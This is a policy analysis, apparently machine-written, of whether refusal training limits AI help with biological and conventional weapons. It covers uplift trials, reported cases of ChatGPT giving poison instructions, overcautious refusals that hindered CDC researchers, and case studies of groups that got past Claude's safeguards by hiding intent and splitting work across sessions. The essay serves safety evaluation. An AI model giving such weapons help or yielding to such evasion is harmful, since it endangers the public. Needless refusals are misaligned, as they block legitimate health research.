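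Comparing people who have only the internet with people who also have a model measures how much the model helps. To measure how much of that help refusal training prevents, researchers need a third group, which uses a version of the model that never refuses. Suppose that 20% of people succeed with the internet alone, 30% with the ordinary model, and 50% with the version that never refuses. The model could have added 30 percentage points, and its refusals prevented 20 of them. Without the third group, researchers would see only a 10-point gain and couldn't tell whether refusals or the model's limited knowledge had kept it small.

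A trial with safer tasks is a weaker test of a model's refusals, because the model is less likely to refuse to help with them.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers gave 76 participants access to the internet and the other 77 access to both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

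The tasks were harmless but together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks, out of five, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

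Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers had switched off the models' safety classifiers. That doesn't by itself remove the refusals a model learned in training, but the tasks gave the models little reason to refuse. The trial therefore provides evidence about how useful the models were, but almost none about how well misuse training works.

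### Why "not significant" isn't zero

People with AI were about a fifth less likely to finish (5.2% against 6.6%, a ratio of 0.79). But this result rests on only nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, AI might have cut it to as little as 1.6% or raised it to as much as 17%.

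Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, far higher than the rates they observed. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence against the dramatic effect that many people feared, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

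The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group's successes came about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

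Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 86%. This analysis uses more of the data than the main comparison does, but it deserves less weight than a planned one because the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

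These findings apply to the models of mid-2025, which are far behind today's. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and helped run the trial. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million and says the work took four people more than a year. It recommends running such trials every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release.

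### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Hong and colleagues found some evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge held the novices back. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an earlier pilot with novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also treats skill as one of the main barriers. It distinguishes between helping someone describe a biological design and helping them carry it out.

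But wrong advice explains part of the 2025 result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute. They looked at a step in the DNA task that requires only a computer, choosing the right components from a list. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones.

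By the new count, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That is about twice the 21% success rate under the original count. The higher figure probably overstates novices' practical skills a little, since the people who chose the right components may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, many participants failed before their practical skills made much difference.

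This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. Better text won't improve anyone's manual skill, but it can correct bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The 2025 models also did much worse on badly written questions, which novices tend to ask.

The participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although pictures can help to show what has gone wrong in an experiment. Those who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. A trial of medical advice had a similar problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports that models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them.

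### Trials on paper and on screen

Most uplift trials ask people only to answer questions or write a plan, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work but doesn't test whether they could do that work.

In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had people of varied expertise plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Chatbot access did not significantly change how workable the plans were. The participants used ordinary models and had trouble with refusals. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on questions about creating a biological threat, and supplied research versions of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. The biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was significant. Both studies used models now several generations old.

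Anthropic's trials in 2025 showed a clearer effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says that people using Claude Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than people using Google search or earlier models. The company then added stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education.

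Access to AI models helps novices most on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices spent up to 13 hours on computer-based biology problems. Those with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. However, the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

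A fourfold gain in on-screen tasks is consistent with no clear gain in the laboratory, where novices also need practical skill. The on-screen result still suggests that lack of knowledge is a weaker barrier than it was.

In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by giving biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The plans written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet.

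Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best still contained two fatal errors. Anthropic adds that even a perfect plan would be hard for experts to carry out. The groups were also small, so a difference of one error between models is weak evidence about the models themselves. In an earlier trial, people using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged only 5.6 errors, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

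### The comparison nobody made

These trials differ in whether the model could still refuse:

| Trial | Safeguards on the model | Result compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Ordinary public models | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research versions, weaker safeguards | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Removed | Clearly better plans |
| Hong and colleagues | Classifiers off | No significant difference on the core tasks |
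| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Apparently ordinary models | About four times as accurate |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Removed | Significantly better plans |

None of the trials gave one group an ordinary model and another group the same model without refusals, so they can't show how much uplift misuse training prevents. Refusals may not explain the difference between the results of RAND's trial and Anthropic's, because the models, tasks and participants also differed.

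In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic says that uplift trials and expert tests were prone to underperformance because of refusals, so it mostly used a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards removed. This suggests that refusals hinder people who ask fairly openly about a dangerous problem they are working on, though Anthropic doesn't quantify the effect.

By contrast, Scale Labs, which ran the on-screen trial with SecureBio and two universities, reports that refusals didn't appear to have a meaningful effect. Participants could use several models, so if one refused, they could ask another, and much of the work resembled ordinary science.

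Even a trial with all three groups would measure only how refusals affect volunteers. A volunteer paid by the hour may give up after a refusal, whereas someone with a serious purpose would try again or download an open-weight model. The trial would still be worth running. Companies already make versions without refusals for testing, so adding a group with the ordinary model would mostly mean recruiting a few dozen more people.

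### What novices can't tell us about experts

A result for novices doesn't carry over to experts. Experts have less to learn from a model, but they can ask better questions, notice wrong answers and do the laboratory work. If the novices were held back by a lack of practical skill, a skilled team wouldn't have that problem.

The evidence on who gains most is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists gained more than the students, though the difference could be due to chance. When Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists test Mythos Preview in April 2026, several independently concluded that it helps users most in the areas they know least about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

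The specialists gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. They could consistently produce largely feasible catastrophe scenarios with its help. In a separate exercise, ten biologists without weapons experience used the model, but none produced a plan that graders considered both strongly improved by it and likely to work. The model sometimes elaborated on a hopeless idea without telling the user that it was hopeless.

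A later exercise suggests that the gap between specialists and other scientists is narrowing. In an evaluation of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave the teams 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three didn't. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the other teams', and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. With only five teams and no group working without AI, these results are suggestive at best. Seven of the nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model, but the exercise didn't measure that uplift.

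None of the laboratory trials compared trained scientists working with a model to those working without one. METR explains that such trials would be much harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. They would also need closer oversight, since a team that succeeded might have made something dangerous. Researchers therefore know least about how much models help skilled teams, which are also the users that refusals are least likely to stop.

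### Where Anthropic draws the line

Companies have to decide what to release without waiting for such trials. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold, but that it was treating the model as if it had. This is the right way to handle the uncertainty that the trials leave, because mistakenly leaving safeguards off could do far more harm than mistakenly adding them, which hinders some legitimate science.

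Anthropic rewrote the higher threshold in August 2026. In April, it covered models that could significantly help teams with expert backing to cause far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted then that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave such teams significant help just by making them more productive. The threshold now covers models that can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 couldn't do this, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

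The new wording is easier to test, but a model wouldn't meet the threshold if it halved the time a state programme needed to finish its work and the programme already employed the specialists. Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos 5.1's more advanced biological abilities, so its safeguards go further than its threshold requires.

The company reached the same decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the results of the latest exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the higher threshold, but complains that it isn't clear what result would have changed the decision.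 He also doubts that these methods would warn of a sudden jump in advance.

That complaint is fair. The estimated time saved nearly doubled between two models while feasibility stayed low. A company that hasn't said beforehand which measure matters can always cite the one that hasn't changed.

### What forecasters expect

Trials measure performance on a task, but policymakers want to know the chance of a catastrophe. To connect the two, researchers have asked experts for forecasts. In the best-known attempt, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

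The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. When experts assumed that AI models had reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median rose to 1.5%, or about one every 67 years. The experts also estimated how the risk would change under various safeguards. These estimates are useful for comparing policies, but they are opinions about what safeguards would achieve and can't replace the missing trial.

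The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% isn't purely an estimate of what chatbots would cause. A world in which models match the best virologists probably also has better biological design tools and cheaper laboratory automation, and some experts may have had those in mind.

The Institute's researchers later tested forecasters against a real result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of Hong and colleagues' trial before it was known. The forecasters included virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

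| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though the ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. If experts misjudge an eight-week trial in their own field by this much, their estimates of a rare epidemic deserve a good deal of caution. Nobody can check those estimates in the same way, because a single year without an epidemic is almost as likely if the risk is 1.5% as if it is 0.3%.

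The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their forecasts for 2028 running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The survey counted accidental leaks from laboratories as well as attacks, and refusals can do little about accidental leaks. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast, nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

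Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median forecast of the epidemic risk rose to 0.7%. This fivefold gain in the laboratory only roughly doubled the forecast risk, presumably because an attacker would still need materials, a motive and a way to avoid getting caught. The forecasters didn't expect a gain like that soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would finish if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. That looks low now that newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held the first group back.

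## Reports of individual users seeking poisons, pathogens and explosives

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since OpenAI upgraded it the previous summer. Some of them got detailed answers. According to press accounts, many of the users were fairly open about what they wanted. Training a model to refuse misuse should work best on such open requests, so these failures are more troubling than one that took a team of specialists a week to produce.

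### What the newspaper found

*Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) lists the newspaper's sources as current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. People familiar with the matter said experts in biology and terrorism had reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow some of the instructions.

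Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of the investigation, describes a user who asked how to make a highly toxic substance, got thorough instructions, and then expressed a wish to kill their parents. Even without a stated motive, the request was grounds for refusal, because very few people have a good reason to want step-by-step instructions for making a poison.

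This is better evidence than a count of refusals because specialists checked what the answers contained. But they judged the answers' accuracy, not how much they added to a user's ability to cause harm. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* treats it as an open question whether chatbots create new risks or just make existing information easier to find. Novices may also struggle to carry out the instructions, as most of those in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did.

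That trial is less reassuring about poisons, because killing one person with poison can take far less skill than making a virus. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons.

OpenAI also said it designs its models to decline harmful requests and evaluates their safety before release. It said it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information, and that it refers them to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. It had banned the users in question.

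None of this contradicts the newspaper's account, because a company can detect and ban someone who already has an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) argued that if the model helped someone and the other safeguards failed to block the answer, OpenAI would detect the misuse and respond before it led to severe harm. Such a response includes banning the user, but the user would still have the instructions.

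### The risk rating and the pressure to refuse less

According to The Decoder, OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn.

OpenAI originally rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and said publicly that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Lowering the rating was reasonable if later testing showed that the model couldn't do this, but it would be much more serious if OpenAI did so to make the product less restrictive. The reported facts fit either explanation. The rating measures what a model can do rather than how reliably it refuses, so repeated harmful answers don't necessarily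 make a lower rating wrong. But answers that experts call deadly accurate are some evidence of capability, and they make the decision harder to defend.

Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers. The concern was reasonable, since Digi.no reports that Claude hindered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by refusing questions that contained the word "pathogen". But it justifies answering virology questions much more than it justifies providing poison recipes, and a general instruction to refuse less doesn't distinguish between them.

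Judging by OpenAI's tests, GPT-5's training was no worse than its predecessor's. OpenAI tested both models, without their other safeguards, on borderline and high-risk biology prompts that resembled real traffic. GPT-5's reasoning version gave acceptable answers to 95.7% of them, compared with 89.9% for o3. Other safeguards would still have to catch 43 bad answers for every 1,000 such prompts. OpenAI describes automatic monitors that cover all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning models, but a faster model answers most questions in ChatGPT. If the faster model wrote some of the answers in the investigation, those monitors may not have been checking them.

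### How 99% refusal can leave hundreds of failures

Suppose that people send a chatbot 50,000 requests for help with poisons or weapons in a year, and it refuses 99% of them. It still answers 500. A reporter who obtained those 500 conversations would have a shocking and accurate story, but couldn't work out the refusal rate from it, because very different models could have produced the same number of failures:

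| Dangerous requests in a year | Share refused | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 500 |
| 50,000 | 99% | 500 |
| 500,000 | 99.9% | 500 |

These numbers are invented, but 50,000 such requests a year isn't an unreasonably high guess. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so that would be about one request a year for every 18,000 users.

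The share of people stopped can also be lower than the share of requests refused. If the 50,000 requests come from 10,000 people who each ask five times, and each request has an independent 1% chance of success, then about 490 people, or 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵), get at least one answer.

The "hundreds" of users in the Journal's investigation all asked, but only some got detailed instructions. They make up at most about one in a million weekly users, too few to plausibly include everyone who asked. They are probably the users whom OpenAI's systems or staff picked out. Reviewers would worry more about conversations in which the model answered than about ones in which it refused, so the failure rate in this group may be much higher than among everyone who asked. But the count also leaves out anyone whose requests nobody noticed.

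Some of the users may not have been dangerous. Pearl thinks the newspaper strongly implied that these were real uses rather than tests, but CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) says it is unclear whether people who made similar attempts on other companies' chatbots meant harm or were testing the system. Employees have good reasons to stay anonymous, but the anonymity of the Journal's sources makes the users' intent harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell how many conversations each source saw or how they chose the ones they described.

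OpenAI reports a test of GPT-5's reasoning version on the platform of Gray Swan, a company that invites people to attack AI models. Participants made 28,367 attempts to get answers about biological weapons, and 277 (0.98%) succeeded. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that its monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two were grading mistakes. The participants were trying to break the model, so we can infer little about ordinary users from the success rate.

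Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in June 2025 that 99% performance wouldn't be sufficient for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). He was right about pathogens that could spread, because one success might kill thousands of people. With ordinary poisons, each success threatens a few people, so stopping 99% of requests would prevent most of the harm the answers could cause.

### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

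Police and court records come closer to showing whether an answer mattered, because they start from something a person did or allegedly planned.

On 1 January 2025, an American soldier killed himself as the rented Tesla Cybertruck he had loaded with explosive material blew up outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI replied that the model had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. A warning is weaker than a refusal, so the model's refusal training seems to have done little to hinder him. But he had served in the special forces and could have found the same information with a search engine, so ChatGPT probably saved him some time.

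The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 is more worrying because the bomb was powerful. It killed the bomber and injured four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives, which suggests that the program answered at least some of his questions. They also accused a second man of supplying him with a large quantity of bomb-making chemicals. The chemicals probably helped him more than the chatbot did, since instructions for explosives were in print long before chatbots existed, but he still needed the materials to build the bomb.

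In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of preparing a toxin for a terrorist attack. He reportedly consulted a chatbot, but the reports don't establish that it refused any of his requests or told him anything new. He had medical training, and reference books have described the toxin for decades.

A poisoner's questions can look ordinary. In February 2026, South Korean police accused a woman of murdering two men with drugged drinks. They said she had asked ChatGPT about the dangers of combining the substances, and they treated her questions as evidence that she knew the drinks could kill. People who take the drug as medicine need the same warning. A model that refused to give it would put many patients at risk, and a poisoner could still read it in the leaflet that comes with the medicine.

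Pearl argues that most of the sinister help chatbots have allegedly given so far is general advice and encouragement. He cites a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles and then used them in a successful attack. The chatbot's answer may well have helped, but the attackers also practised a great deal, and Pearl thinks a good book on motorcycling would have served them just as well. Nothing in such a request would lead a trained model to refuse it.

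Lone attackers have also built explosives without AI. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. It uses the case to question whether tacit knowledge is as big a barrier as many safety assessments assume, and argues that models can put into words much of what such a project needs. The argument is more convincing for explosives than for viruses. If it is right, withholding good instructions does more to stop a determined amateur than sceptics think, at least where the amateur can't easily find them elsewhere.

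All these cases came to light because somebody carried out an attack or the police suspected that they would. A person who asks a chatbot for a poison, gets a refusal and gives up leaves no court record, so case records almost never show when misuse training has worked, though they can show when it has failed. A growing number of cases could simply mean that more people, including criminals, use chatbots for all kinds of tasks.

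### Whether to tell the police

OpenAI didn't report the users in the Journal's investigation to the authorities, and no US federal law required it to. When it released GPT-5, it had said only that it might notify law enforcement in extreme cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) is more specific. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and the company notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. A case can meet its criteria even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time.

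The user who wanted to kill their parents had mentioned a target and a method. Unless reviewers had strong grounds for thinking this person wasn't serious, a ban alone was a poor response because it left the parents no safer.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user over conversations about violence. It considered telling the police but decided that the risk didn't meet its threshold for doing so. In February 2026, that person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A report might not have prevented the shooting, but the police could have checked things that OpenAI couldn't see, such as earlier incidents and access to guns.

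The main argument against reporting more users is that most alarming conversations are harmless. In a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 35% of those that OpenAI's biology monitor flagged as dangerous were not dangerous. Human reviewers can remove many of these false alarms, but the police would still visit some students, novelists and people with frightening thoughts. Others might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have calmed them down, or switch to an open-weight model.

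Companies can report on a large scale when the law tells them what to report and to whom. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. But asking about a poison, unlike possessing an image of child abuse, usually isn't a crime in itself, so reviewers of weapons queries have to judge what someone might do next.

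The police can also ask for a user's data. OpenAI (2026) tells governments that it will disclose data in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. It received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Requesting data only helps when the police already suspect someone.

A bill that Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in May 2026 would require AI companies to alert the authorities to evidence of dangerous threats, according to Digi.no. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, focuses more on the models. It would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including those involving biological and chemical threats, according to CybersecAsia.

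A duty to report only people who both seek the means to kill and express a wish to kill would cover the clearest cases without sending every odd biology question to the police. It would not cover people who don't reveal their intentions, including researchers working for a state.

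## Company investigations of organised weapons work

An engineering team that works with a chatbot for months is harder to recognise than a person who asks for a poison in a single conversation. In September 2026, Anthropic described several such teams in a report on accounts it had banned since December 2025. Six cases concern conventional weapons and five concern biology. All involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the more closely guarded Fable and Mythos models.

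These cases are the most direct public evidence on weapon design because investigators could see what people asked for, what they got and occasionally what they did with it. Anthropic finds suspicious activity through automated tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. It credits its internal investigations with finding the four cases in which people were developing weapons or targeting software.

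### A missile programme in Yemen

Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen working on three weapons: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Anthropic doesn't name the group, but Volz writes in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context makes clear it was the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia.

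The group already had hardware and knew how to work with it, and it used Claude to do the work of software engineers. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the group developed software to steer and stabilise a vehicle in flight, and tested it in simulation. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the first one's code.

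Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole project. It then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

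We can't tell from one failed launch how good Claude's code was, since rockets fail for many reasons. But the group's quick return suggests that it relied on Claude to diagnose problems, which would normally take an experienced engineer, so the help was probably substantial. It is much less clear whether the help was irreplaceable, because a group that can build a rocket may also be able to find programmers or run an open-weight model.

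Knowing what share of the requests "many" refers to would be useful, but it wouldn't settle how much the safeguards achieved, because a refusal hinders a skilled team only when it withholds something the team can't get another way. If the safeguards blocked 80 of 100 requests and the group could write that code itself, it lost some time. If they blocked only five, but nobody in the group could write that code, the project might have stalled.

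This case may be better evidence about trained refusals than the biology cases are. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) explains that the company introduced new classifiers for weapons development after it found this kind of misuse. Trained refusals therefore probably did a larger share of the blocking in Yemen than they do in biology, where strong classifiers were already running. If so, they caught requests that looked like weapons work and missed some that looked like flight software, much as one would expect if harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole. But Anthropic doesn't say which safeguard blocked which request.

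### A drone swarm built by freelancers

A small Russian team set out in May 2026 to build a swarm of explosive drones. Anthropic thinks the team's members were freelancers who did both civilian and military work and had ties to a regional university. They claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

The team knew enough to set up a simulator, train an image-recognition model and load code onto real circuit boards. It used Claude to build the core software, including the parts that coordinated the drones and guided them to a target. The design let a drone choose its own targets, including people, and order the detonation without a human decision. A small language model on board would have controlled the drone, so a ban from Claude couldn't disable what the team had already finished.

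Hidden intent is a weaker excuse for the safeguards' failure in this case than in the Yemen case. The team sorted footage of the fighting in Ukraine into "enemy" and "friendly" targets, and it repeatedly used a location in the Donetsk region as its demonstration strike point. Perhaps no single session contained all of this, but it is hard to see why a civilian project would have needed any of it. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused the team's requests.

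Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the group were used only for ordinary freelance programming. An identity check at sign-up might have revealed the location the team had disguised, but otherwise it would have shown only that the members were programmers with clients.

### Software and paperwork for a navy and an army

In two of the Chinese cases, the users seem to have been doing their jobs in a state's defence industry. One claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector, but Anthropic thinks they worked with a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to sell an anti-torpedo system to the Chinese navy. Claude helped to write a specification for the software that aims and times the interception, a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, and a comparison, based on public information, with American systems. After each draft, the user had Claude criticise the proposal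 as a hostile expert would, then revised it.

Claude also wrote parts of the control software, but it mostly contributed documents. These still count as uplift in Anthropic's looser sense, because preparing proposals and compliance papers takes up much of the time needed to turn an idea into a weapon. This kind of help is almost impossible to prevent by withholding dangerous facts, because the user seems to have had the technical knowledge already and needed someone to write it up and criticise it.

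The other user was a defence researcher. Account data and flagged content linked the researcher to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. With Claude's help, the researcher built about 16 software modules for planning how to jam an opponent's radar and suppress its air defences, and took them through 12 versions. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases.

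Until then, the software might have looked like a general simulation of electronic warfare, although it always had a military purpose. The user had also connected it to a model running on an internal network, so some of the work could presumably continue after the ban.

Neither user had much to fear from the consequences that might deter a lone criminal. If their own government wanted the work done, it was very unlikely to prosecute them, and a banned account would only be an inconvenience.

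### Orders that looked mundane

The last two conventional cases involved no weapons software. In one, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, apparently for Russian government and defence customers. The goods included magnetic sensors, several thousand solar cells made for spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrew.

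The manager already knew the customers and the Russian tender system. Claude found suppliers and intermediaries, compared prices, filled in spreadsheets and drafted letters in three languages. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to catch because each request seems mundane, as most of the requests in this case did. Training a model to refuse tasks such as drafting a request for a quotation would make it much less useful to ordinary businesses, which need the same help.

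Much of this case supports the argument that the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, but some of the requests did. Claude also helped write briefings for the manager's director that explicitly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A model trained to refuse misuse could have recognised this from a single page.

In the other case, a Chinese user who said they edited an internal defence publication spent dozens of sessions on foreign microwave weapons and the companies that supply their parts. Claude searched public information and helped write briefings for senior officials, including a 23-page report. The user already had a professional analyst's methods, and Claude made the work faster. Since the sources were public, refusing would mostly have slowed the research.

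### How well models do without an expert

All these users were skilled, so it is hard to separate what they knew from what Claude contributed. Anthropic therefore published tests in which models worked alone. Each model had to write software to fly a simulated drone into a vehicle. It got 12 launches per trial and could revise its code after each one.

| Model | Parked, easily visible vehicle | Moving vehicle | All nine settings |
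|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The percentages are the share of launches that hit the target. No model consistently succeeded in the settings with camouflage, decoys or a vehicle that tried to escape. The simulation is much simpler than a battlefield, and Anthropic says it didn't measure uplift directly. It considers the results a lower bound, because a real team would add internet access, physical tests and its own judgement.

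Opus 5 did better than either Mythos model, although Anthropic restricts the Mythos models and not Opus 5. A company that reserves its strongest models for vetted users may therefore still give everyone access to the model best suited to a particular kind of weapons work.

Kimi K3, the only open-weight model in this set of tests, was far behind at hitting vehicles but closer on an easier task. When the task was to drop a weight near a stationary target, 83% of Kimi's flights came within five metres, compared with 92% for Sonnet 5 and nearly all for Opus 5. For a slowly moving target, the figures were 53% for Kimi and 76% for Opus 5. Anthropic warns against mistaking that gap for safety, which is fair because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

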